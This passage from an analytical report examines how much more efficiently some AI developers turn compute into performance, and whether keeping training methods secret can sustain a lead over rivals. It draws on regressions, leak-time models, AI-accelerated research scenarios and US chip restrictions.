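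Other evidence favors Patel. In Patel and Han's small-scale experiment, better datasets saved more compute than better recipes did. Distillation also gave DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model a much higher score than reinforcement learning alone did, as one would expect if good examples can substitute for a good method.

The lag alone cannot show how a rival caught up, but the amount of compute the rival used could help. A company that had copied the leader's data without learning its methods should need more training compute than the leader to reach the same score on tests that neither company had seen.

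## How large are the efficiency differences between developers?

Estimates range from almost nothing to about 60-fold for how much more performance one developer gets than another from the same training compute. Models from a single developer can differ nearly as much. None of these figures isolates the effect of secret algorithms, because they also include differences in data, distillation and post-training, as well as errors in the compute estimates.

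### From test scores to compute factors

The broadest comparison is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026). They compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, after correcting for lucky guesses. They use "secret sauce" to mean any lasting efficiency advantage of one company, including better data.

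Their regression splits each model's transformed score into a constant, an effect of compute, an effect of the release period, an effect of the developer, and a remainder for the individual model:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c log₁₀ c + δ_t + ν_j + ε

Here y is the score as a fraction and c is the training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where gains are harder to make. Models from the same period share δ_t, and models from the same developer share ν_j. The reference group is small developers outside the ten named companies.

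The fitted β_c is 0.79, so ten times as much compute would raise a score of 30% to about 49%. To express a developer effect as a compute factor M, we ask how much extra compute would raise the log-odds by the same amount. Setting β_c log₁₀ M equal to ν_j gives

M = 10^(ν_j/β_c)

Microsoft's effect is 1.407. Dividing this by 0.789 gives 1.78, so its factor is 10^1.78, or about 60. Microsoft's models scored like small developers' models with about 60 times the compute. The ranges below are calculated from the published standard errors, with β_c held fixed.

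| Developer | Compute factor | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | 41–92 |
| Microsoft | 60 | 37–99 |
| 01.AI | 23 | 9–57 |
| xAI | 13 | 0.2–950 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2–550 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.2–380 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 | 2–22 |
| Google | 6 | 2–19 |
| Meta | 5 | 1–23 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6–8 |

The same conversion gives a factor of 7.5 for shared progress between the first and last periods, or a factor of about 3.5 per year, which is consistent with other field-wide estimates.

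Whether OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were more or less efficient than small developers cannot be determined from the data, because they use far more compute than the reference group and the comparison depends on extending the fitted line a long way. For a model with 3,000 times the compute, raising the slope by its standard error of 0.19 would raise the predicted log-odds by 0.67, removing most of OpenAI's estimated advantage of 0.81.

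The slope also differs between small and large models. Among the ten named companies, it is 1.10 for the half of the models with less compute and 0.47 for the half with more, so an advantage of 0.5 in log-odds converts to a factor of 2.9 for the smaller models and 12 for the larger ones. Nvidia ranks first in the full sample but last among the large models, where Microsoft is about level with Google. A company's factor therefore depends partly on the sizes of the models it released.

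### What a developer effect includes

Nvidia probably ranks high largely because of how the regression counts compute. Mertens and colleagues tracked the least compute any of the ten companies used to reach a score of 15%. It fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting an existing model from 15 billion parameters to 4.2 billion, then training the smaller network on 94 billion tokens to imitate the original.

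That last step took 6 × 4.2 × 10^9 × 94 × 10^9, or 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, which matches the figure in the regression. Nvidia had trained the original model on 8 trillion tokens, using about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. If we include that run, Minitron took almost six times as much compute as Flan-UL2, so the 50-fold saving disappears.

Distillation can make a developer with ordinary methods appear much more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1 into smaller Qwen models cut the pretraining compute needed for a given performance several-fold on difficult science questions and by several orders of magnitude on mathematics. It guesses, with low confidence, that the saving for broad abilities is several-fold, which is as large as most of the developer factors in the table. Ho, Denain and colleagues removed distilled models before relating capability to compute, but Mertens and colleagues kept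 them.

Microsoft's factor has a similar problem. Its Phi models were trained partly on synthetic textbooks and exercises generated by larger models, and the regression leaves out the compute used to generate them. This material may also resemble the exam-style questions in MMLU-Pro more closely than web text does. If so, some of the factor of 60 reflects preparation for this kind of test and would not carry over to other tasks. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) describes training on task-specific data late in pretraining as standard practice, so this problem is not unique to Microsoft.

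The reference group is also unusual because many small developers had fine-tuned another company's model. The leaderboard that supplied most of the data included 770 models built on only 211 base models. Microsoft's factor therefore partly compares its models with other developers' adaptations of existing models, such as Meta's.

### Differences within one company

Mertens and colleagues also examined ε, the variation that remained after the regression accounted for developer, period and compute. Among the ten companies' models, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, which is the difference between scoring about 60% and about 30% with the same compute. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the ratio was 186.

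Some of this spread must be noise, because any error in a model's estimated compute ends up in the remainder. The spread also includes specialization and, because ν_j is constant over the whole period, any difference between a company's rate of progress and the field's. But large differences within a company occur. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) reported that nine months of work on architecture, optimization and data had cut the compute needed to match Llama 4 Maverick by more than a factor of 10.

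Post-training can also make models differ in capability even when they were equally good after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's pretraining losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's combined capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A benchmark comparison would show such differences between developers or models, but not which stage of training produced them.

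### Does compute explain 80 to 90% of the best models' performance?

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Compute accounted for 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best model of the last.

These shares depend on where the counting starts. The published coefficients reproduce both if the starting point is a model with about 10^18 FLOP. Starting from 10^21 would give 62% and 84%. The change from one model to the other doesn't depend on that choice:

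| Source of the change | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total, from 30.2% to 84.6% | +2.5 |

On these figures, compute alone would have produced more than the whole gain. However, the figures depend on the assumption that OpenAI used 10^27.6 FLOP for GPT-4.5, about 5,000 times as much as Meta used for Llama 2. OpenAI has not published the number, and the regression relies on an outside website's estimates for large closed models.

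The regression's compute estimate for GPT-4.5 is probably much too high. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* quotes Karpathy as saying that the model had ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, and Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* gives the same ratio. GPT-4 is usually estimated at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put GPT-4.5 at 2 × 10^26, a twentieth of the figure in the regression. A commenter on *OpenAI releases GPT-4.5* put the largest models of the time at 3 to 6 × 10^26. If GPT-4.5 used 2 × 10^26 FLOP and the slope stayed the same, compute would explain 1.9 of the 2.5 points, or about three-quarters.

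Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the website's estimates and still found that compute dominated. In that version, the best model was DeepSeek-V3, with 10^25.8 FLOP. But that figure appears to count all 671 billion parameters for each of the 14.8 trillion training tokens, although only 37 billion process each token. Counting only those gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 18 times less and close to Epoch AI's estimate of 4 × 10^24 for R1.

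DeepSeek-V3 scored 73.2%, a gain of 1.8 in log-odds over Llama 2. Correcting its compute figure lowers the share of that gain explained by compute from about 80% to about 27%. The 27% is not a replacement estimate, because correcting every mixture-of-experts model would also change the slope. But this check cannot support a share of 80 to 90%.

The analysis also excludes ten reasoning models, including o1, because the data don't include the compute these models use while answering. When Mertens and colleagues added them back, compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

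More recent models make compute a less reliable proxy for performance. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said on December 4, 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), this figure includes reinforcement learning. Anthropic therefore trained much stronger models than GPT-4.5 with less than a fortieth of the compute that the regression estimates for GPT-4.5. Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

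### Secret recipes against published ones

The Chinese outlet IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026) that McCandlish also said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data. The upper limit of 10^26 FLOP is too loose to test this claim. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, whose method is public, took roughly 8 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain. A Claude model just under the limit would have used 12 times as much, enough to explain a considerable lead without better methods, while one that used 10^25 FLOP would have had almost no compute advantage.

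Amodei's "compute multipliers" are also hard to interpret as advantages over rivals, because Anthropic may discover a method that OpenAI already uses. When Amodei compared the costs of two actual models, DeepSeek's public recipe did fairly well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and DeepSeek reported a cost of about $6 million for V3, which it trained roughly 7 to 10 months later. Amodei argued that one would expect an eightfold saving by then, given the usual fall in costs and V3's weaker performance. By his reckoning, DeepSeek was at best on the trend, but not far behind it.

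The regression's results for large models seem to give more support to the idea that secrecy protects an efficiency advantage. xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have the three highest developer effects, equivalent to using compute 2.4 to 7 times as efficiently as DeepSeek. But the 18-fold overcount of V3's compute is larger than any of these advantages. If the data for DeepSeek's other large models contain similar errors, correcting them would put DeepSeek ahead of all three.

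Comparisons of pretraining loss avoid some of these problems. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) estimates from other companies' charts that the recipe for Meta's Muse Spark is 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2's, and that Kimi K3's is 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. Meta has not disclosed Muse Spark's architecture, data or training methods, according to *Life After Llama*, whereas Moonshot AI has described K3 in a paper. The two estimates imply that Muse Spark's recipe is only about 1.3 times as efficient as K3's, though this figure is rough because the companies measured their gains on different texts.

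Magic, a company that is developing coding models, reports a much larger advantage for its own recipe. It fitted a scaling law to its models and compared them with open-weight base models on text that it had kept out of training. These are its estimates of how many times more compute the other recipes needed for the same loss:

| Test text | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra |
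|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48 | 31 | 47 |
| Recent research papers | 45 | 41 | 35 |
| Worked mathematics problems | 127 | 58 | 15 |

This is the best evidence here that an unpublished recipe can be far more efficient than a published one. Magic attributes the gain to tens of changes, including data curation, so the result doesn't establish that it has a secret algorithm. The advantage over DeepSeek-V4 Pro was 120-fold on computer science papers but 21-fold on mathematics papers, which suggests that data matters. A dataset rich in computer science could easily produce that gap, whereas a better optimizer alone would be unlikely to.

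### What would identify a secret algorithm

An evaluator could separate the effects of a company's algorithms and its data by applying Patel and Han's design to rival companies instead of different years. Suppose company A's model outperforms company B's at equal compute. If A's recipe still outperforms B's when both are trained on B's data, A has better algorithms. If B's recipe matches A's when both are trained on A's data, A's advantage came from its data.

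The evaluator would have to tune both recipes equally well and count the compute used for teacher models and synthetic text. Using fresh text and private tests would reduce the risk of rewarding developers for preparing for a benchmark. The runs would also have to cover several scales, because some gains grow with compute. Meta estimated its tenfold gain from fits to small models, so a direct test at full scale could give a different number.

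A's recipe may be better only because it uses published methods that B has not adopted, so the evaluator would next compare it with the best combination of published methods. If A's recipe still wins, reverting its unpublished components one at a time would show which ones matter and how much compute each saves.

Nobody outside the companies can run this experiment without their code and data. An independent evaluator with access could report the compute factor without revealing the method. Otherwise, outsiders can measure how much a secret method was worth only after its owner publishes it, by adding it to an existing recipe and recording the gain. However, companies may choose to publish the methods they value least.

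## Can secrecy about algorithms give a lasting lead?

Secrecy can preserve a lead only while the leader finds new methods as fast as old ones reach its rivals. A typical lead of six months is equivalent to having roughly 1.3 to 3 times as much compute. That matters a great deal between companies of similar size, but much less against a rival with a tenth of the chips. The lead could become far larger if AI systems speed up the leader's research and rivals can't copy the results any faster.

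### The case for secrecy

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) argues that secret methods could soon matter more than chips. He assumed that methods improve by a factor of about 3.2 each year, with further gains from post-training and tools. Until a year or two earlier, researchers had published nearly everything, so companies differed mainly in how much hardware they could afford. The leading companies had since stopped publishing, so he expected American laboratories to be years ahead unless their secrets leaked. He estimated that this lead would be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. For comparison, he guessed that US export controls on chips raised Chinese developers' computing costs about threefold.

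He also thought the most valuable secrets were still to come. Developers were running out of internet text, so more compute alone would eventually stop helping, and companies were looking for a new approach based on reinforcement learning and synthetic data. A rival without that approach would be stuck however many chips it had. He thought a lead of one or two years would give the leader time to make very powerful systems safe, but one or two months would not.

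Aschenbrenner believes companies can keep algorithmic secrets, because probably only dozens of people need to know the key details of any one breakthrough. He cites quantitative trading firms, which keep their edge even though people have told him they could give away their firm's edge in an hour's conversation. The comparison gives his view some support, but it is imperfect because trading firms don't let outsiders query their strategies. AI companies sell access to their models, and rivals can learn from each new product which approach works.

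AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors, gives secrets a smaller role. In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its best company stays about six months behind the American leader while Chinese spies constantly steal algorithmic secrets. The race changes when China steals a model's weights, because by then the model can do research itself.

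Dean (2025), a co-author of the scenario, doubts that companies can keep their methods from a determined government any time soon. *Security Forecast*, Dean's supplement to the scenario, estimates that a spy could do serious damage by leaking one kilobyte of text a month, whereas stealing a model's weights would mean copying about two terabytes. Around 1,000 employees at a leading company know enough to reproduce its recent methods from memory. Dean assumes that about 0.5% of them are leaking to the other side, based on the share of spies in the Manhattan Project. If each employee independently has that chance of leaking, the chance that nobody is leaking is under 1% in a group of 1,000, 37% in a group of 200 and 61% in a group of 100. Dean expects the leading company to cut the group to about 100 once AI does most of the research, and to become secure against the most capable spy agencies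 only in 2028.

### Leaky ideas and decisive compute

Many people who doubt the value of secrecy think that good ideas leak too easily. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, explains why methods are hard to keep secret. A model's weights can stay on a few guarded servers, but a method exists in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Even a very valuable method can be easy to steal; for example, someone could have given away the central idea of the transformer in a phone call. Some methods give an advantage for only weeks before competitors find or surpass them, while others may give one for years. The RAND team still thinks that companies can greatly reduce leaks, but takes no position on which methods they should protect.

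Others think compute matters more than methods, whether or not the methods leak. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that spending on compute has reliably produced more capable models, and that more compute also lets researchers test more algorithmic ideas. On this view, the company with the most chips tends to end up with the best methods too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen method is of little use without the compute, data and engineers to carry it out.

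Recent history doesn't clearly show whether secrecy gives a lasting lead. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert is surprised that the leading closed models had not pulled further ahead of open ones since mid-2025, given how much more compute their developers had. Those developers also kept more of their methods secret. Lambert still expects closed models to pull ahead, partly because their developers can train on feedback from people who use the models at work. He also thinks closed models are already more useful than open ones with similar benchmark scores.

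Diminishing returns may shrink leads of every kind. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE, 2026) describes research in which each extra dollar of training compute improves performance less, so that cheaply trained "meek" models approach the best ones. Whether this happens depends on how performance is measured. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, as Ho, Denain and colleagues assumed, a rival that always has a third of the leader's effective compute stays the same distance behind. The gap closes if returns fall faster than that, as they do when a model's loss approaches the irreducible minimum.

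### What a six-month lead is worth

The simple lead model has two inputs: the factor r by which methods improve each year and the number of months L by which rivals lag. As before, the leader's advantage is equivalent to having r^(L/12) times as much compute. If the leading developers' training compute grows by a factor of g each year, this advantage equals L × log r / log g months of compute growth. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put g at roughly 5. With a lag of six months, the results are as follows.

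| Yearly improvement in methods (r) | Basis | Extra compute a rival needs | Equivalent compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | Patel and Han's small-scale experiment | 1.25 times | 2 months |
| 3 | Typical estimate from released models | 1.7 times | 4 months |
| 10 | Anson Ho's best guess, including post-training | 3.2 times | 9 months |

All three rates include gains from better data, so they overstate the advantage a company can protect by hiding only its algorithms. In Patel and Han's experiment, training recipes alone improved by a factor of 1.24 a year, so a six-month lead is equivalent to having only 1.11 times as much compute.

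In the same model, at Aschenbrenner's rate of a factor of 3.2 a year, an advantage equivalent to 10 times the compute requires rivals to be two years behind, and an advantage of 100 times requires four years. The catch-up lags of three to nine months measured since late 2024 would correspond to factors of 1.3 to 2.4. Aschenbrenner's prediction was conditional on American companies keeping their secrets, so these lags don't refute it. They could mean that secrets leaked, as he feared, or that rivals didn't need them.

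A lead based on secret algorithms lasts only while the leader keeps finding new methods. If algorithms improve threefold a year (r = 3) and the leader finds one new method each month, each method is worth a 9.6% gain. If rivals learn each method six months later, the leader always has six methods they lack, which gives it a lead of about 1.7 times (1.096^6). Each month one method leaks and a new one replaces it, so the lead stays the same even though no secret is more than six months old. If discoveries slow to half that pace, the lead shrinks to 1.3 times within six months, and if they stop, it disappears in the same time. The lead grows only if the leader finds methods faster or keeps each one secret for longer.

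Secrets leak at very different speeds, and a few durable ones could account for most of a lead. L is then the average time to leak, with each method weighted by the logarithm of its gain. Suppose methods that make up 90% of progress leak after three months, while the other 10% stay secret for five years. The average is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 60 = 8.7 months, of which the durable secrets contribute 6. Nobody outside the companies knows the real distribution of leak times.

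How much a lead in algorithms matters depends on the rival's compute. Between two companies with equal compute, a 1.7-fold advantage from better methods is the whole gap in effective compute. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute is behind by a factor of 17, and would still be behind by a factor of 10 if it learned every secret immediately.

### Who benefits when methods improve

The model so far leaves out how better methods affect companies of different sizes. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that any given budget, including the largest, buys better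 performance.

A leader with more compute than its rivals can be the first to reach each new level of capability without keeping anything secret. For example, a leader might have 100 times a small rival's compute, while both use the same public methods, which become three times as efficient each year. If neither buys more chips, the rival can train a model as good as the leader's first one after a little over four years. By then, the leader can train one with 100 times the effective compute of its first.

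Pilz and colleagues add that leaders have tended to increase their spending faster than others and may also have better private methods, both of which widen the gap. The gap narrows when performance nears a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better method can now improve the leader's accuracy only slightly, and everyone else can catch up.

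They also note that a company can lose its technical advantage and keep its market position, because it gained customers and economies of scale while it was ahead. This may be the most plausible way for short-lived secrets to produce a lasting lead. A company that is always six months ahead can earn more, buy more chips and, if Lambert is right about user feedback, collect better training data. Revenue and data would then sustain the lead that secrecy helped to start.

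Methods whose gains grow with scale also favor whoever has the most compute. In small experiments comparing the transformer with the LSTM, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the transformer's gain by about 2.4. If another method behaved the same way and gave the leader a tenfold gain, a rival with a tenth of the compute would get only about a fourfold gain from copying it. The leader loses less when such a secret leaks to a small rival than when it leaks to one with equal compute. A small rival is also less likely to discover the method independently, because its experiments would show a smaller benefit.

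### How much compute does it take to find a method?

Secrets are worth less if rivals can find the same methods with little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper. The estimate for the transformer is 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could perform in a little over a day.

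About half of the innovations could have been developed with no more than GPT-2's training compute, or on no more than eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no training, because they were faster ways to do the same calculation. Barnett concludes that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, since those countries already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

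That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Barnett acknowledges that the estimates leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and everything that closed companies discovered. The later tests can matter a great deal. Muon first succeeded in a test that cost about $10, but Moonshot AI used roughly 10^23 FLOP to confirm it at scale. The list also benefits from hindsight. A rival that knew in advance which 36 ideas would succeed could test them cheaply, but researchers without that knowledge have to try many that fail.

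Among innovations that needed substantial compute to develop, the amount used has also grown 2.5-fold each year (95% interval: 1.9 to 3.4). If that trend continues to 2028, a typical innovation of this kind will take 10^24 FLOP to develop, and a typical team will need about 1,000 H100s. Large Chinese companies could easily afford that many, but most universities could not. Rediscovery should therefore remain possible for a few well-funded rivals, while smaller ones will depend more on what others publish.

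In Barnett's data, DeepSeek had developed only 5 of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3 and took the other 12 from elsewhere. This detail supports the case for secrecy, because even an inventive follower would progress more slowly if everyone else stopped publishing.

### If AI speeds up the leader's research

AI systems that do research could make a short lag much more valuable. If they multiply the leader's speed by m and rivals still get each method L months late, the leader's advantage becomes

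r^(m × L/12)

With r = 3 and a lag of six months, the advantage grows quickly:

| Speed of the leader's research | Extra compute a rival needs |
|---|---|
| Normal | 1.7 times |
| 1.5 times normal | 2.3 times |
| 2 times | 3 times |
| 3 times | 5.2 times |
| 5 times | 16 times |

In AI 2027, the leader's algorithmic research speeds up by factors of 1.5, 2 and then 3 within about a year. At five times the normal speed, six months of research would produce two and a half years of normal progress. That is a 16-fold gain in efficiency, equal to about 20 months of growth in compute.

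However, the lag may not stay at six months. If AI agents helped rivals copy methods five times as fast, the lag would fall to 1.2 months and the advantage would return to 1.7. Rivals would also have their own research agents, only a few months less capable. But rivals would still have to wait for training runs, so the lag probably wouldn't shrink as fast as research sped up.

A burst of fast progress might also end. The AI 2027 team suggests, as an illustration, that the cost of training a given model might halve another 5 to 10 times before methods approach their limits. At r = 3 and five times normal speed, that would take about 8 to 15 months. Rivals would catch up within six months after new secrets stopped coming, so the lead would last only if the acceleration sustained itself.

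### When would acceleration sustain itself?

In the October 2026 paper that supplied one of the efficiency estimates above, Tadepalli works out the conditions for progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and researchers. Tadepalli models AI research as many different tasks that all have to be done. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. Both have to improve fast enough, because if only efficiency improves, research is still limited by how fast people finish the remaining tasks, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

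Each condition compares a rate of improvement with the growth of research effort. Efficiency improves by 0.92 natural-log points a year, while staff at the leading laboratories grows by 0.86, so

efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

A value above 1 means that each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles efficiency, which is enough to produce the next doubling sooner.

For capability, Tadepalli uses the time horizon, which grows by 1.93 log points a year. About 46% of that growth comes from better software. A factor of 1.31, estimated from the lengths of test tasks, converts longer horizons into a smaller share of work that only people can do. The last input, 0.61, measures how easily one research task can substitute for another. The result is

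capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

Both values exceed 1, but the 95% intervals run from 0.45 to 2.5 for efficiency and from 0.6 to 8.2 for capability. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of draws. Tadepalli stresses that the ranges only reflect how much published estimates disagree, so the 49% is not a probability. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws, which is a more robust result. Acceleration sustained itself in none of the draws with efficiency progress in the slowest fifth of its range, and in 85% of those with it in the fastest fifth.

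Secrecy matters much more if efficiency returns are just above 1 than if they are just below it. Above 1, a company that starts six months before a rival on the same path keeps pulling away, so protecting the first months of its lead could be decisive. Below 1, its progress slows and the rival gains on it. The evidence isn't yet good enough to tell which is the case. Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency returns is 1.07, but it would be 1.36 if it used only the estimate from falling inference prices, 1.17 log points a year.

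The most serious objection concerns compute. Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out what they would need for experiments and for training new models. The historical rates also come from years when compute grew rapidly. Forethought points out that if some gains appear only as training runs get larger, methods might improve half as fast if compute stayed fixed. That would halve the returns, from 1.07 to about 0.5, and Forethought accepts that this could prevent a self-sustaining acceleration.

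Forethought gives less weight to limits on data. Developers have improved their data mainly by filtering existing text and paying experts, but AI systems that surpass the experts would have to create better examples themselves. They would also have to learn newly invented methods without anything like the millions of articles and programs that explain the transformer. Forethought argues that these obstacles lengthen every advance by about the same proportion, so progress would be slower but would still accelerate. For example, if successive advances would have taken 12, 8 and 5 months, making each 50% longer gives 18, 12 and 7.5 months.

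This works only if the proportion stays constant, which Forethought argues for but hasn't measured. If examples became harder to improve with every step, the steps could stop getting shorter. Forethought thinks data could significantly delay the earlier stage, in which AI learns to match human researchers.

### The November 2026 chip rule

A recent US chip restriction gives some evidence on whether compute or methods limit a strong follower. Since November 19, 2026, overseas data centers have needed a license to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips. Some operators already providing this service have until February 17, 2027, to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

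Moonshot AI is especially exposed to losing overseas computing power because it rents its computing and prefers overseas suppliers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, cites a person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations who said the company expects the usual six months between major releases to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas computing. The person said data centers in China could not make up the shortfall. Moonshot's next flagship model, Kimi K4, might not appear until around mid-2027.

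Moonshot would keep all its methods, staff and code, so if this forecast is right, compute is what limits it. In the lead model, if the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and its methods improve threefold, its effective compute grows 15-fold. A rival six months behind in both compute and methods would then trail by a factor of 3.9 in effective compute, compared with 1.7 if it were six months behind in methods alone.

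This is a forecast from an unnamed source about a total loss of access that has not happened. The US government will consider license requests case by case. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Other companies depend less on rented Nvidia chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its processors, and that 2027 will be critical in showing whether these systems can sustain long training runs.

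Z.AI's difficulties suggest that access to the leader's outputs matters too. Its GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, missed its planned November release, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, according to a source quoted by The Business Times. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that such blocks mainly affect post-training and the smaller updates between flagship models, while compute limits affect the large pretraining runs that flagships need. Z.AI did release GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, a new design that lets it match models three or four times as large. If that is accurate, better methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips, and they are most valuable to the developers with the fewest chips.

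American officials and companies also treat compute as crucial. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable and of improperly using Nvidia chips to create Kimi K3. Anthropic has published a scenario for 2028 in which authoritarian governments prevail with the help of American compute. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers such as Moonshot, so its view is not neutral.

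### What secrecy costs

Secrecy slows down the researchers who develop new algorithms. Aschenbrenner considers a 10% slowdown and argues that keeping a lead while working at 90% of full speed is better than having everything stolen. His comparison assumes that rivals would advance mainly through theft. If they did, slower research would slow them too, and the security measures would be worthwhile once they lengthened the rivals' lag from 6 months to 6.7.

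If rivals instead do their own research at full speed, a leader slowed by 10% loses 1.2 months of progress every year. Even if strict security lengthened the lag from 6 months to 12, the leader would lose the extra six months within five years. Real rivals fall somewhere between these cases, and Aschenbrenner's 10% is an assumption.

The burden rises steeply with the level of protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels, and the lower ones are mostly good practice that hardly disturbs daily work. At the highest level, staff can't work on secret methods from home, their travel is restricted, and they may have to live on site. Nobody with access to one of the most sensitive areas may have access to another. This is a particular problem in AI research, where the value of one change often depends on what colleagues have changed elsewhere in the training recipe. The 20 experts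 the team consulted largely agreed that strong protection is expensive, but disagreed about when it is worthwhile.

Secret methods also get less outside checking. Outside retests have exposed many supposed improvements as useless and many baselines as badly tuned, and a company that publishes nothing has to find such mistakes with its own staff. It also misses improvements that outsiders would make to its methods, such as the changes that made Muon work in large models. A single company can avoid part of this disadvantage by reading its rivals' papers while publishing nothing, but that stops working if its rivals do the same.

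Governments and the public also have an interest in some of this information. Pilz and colleagues expect the developers with the most compute to be the first whose models have dangerous capabilities, and want those developers to evaluate their models and share information about them before others catch up. A developer can report what its model can do without revealing how it trained the model. But outsiders will find the results harder to interpret if they don't know, for example, whether the developer trained the model on similar tests.
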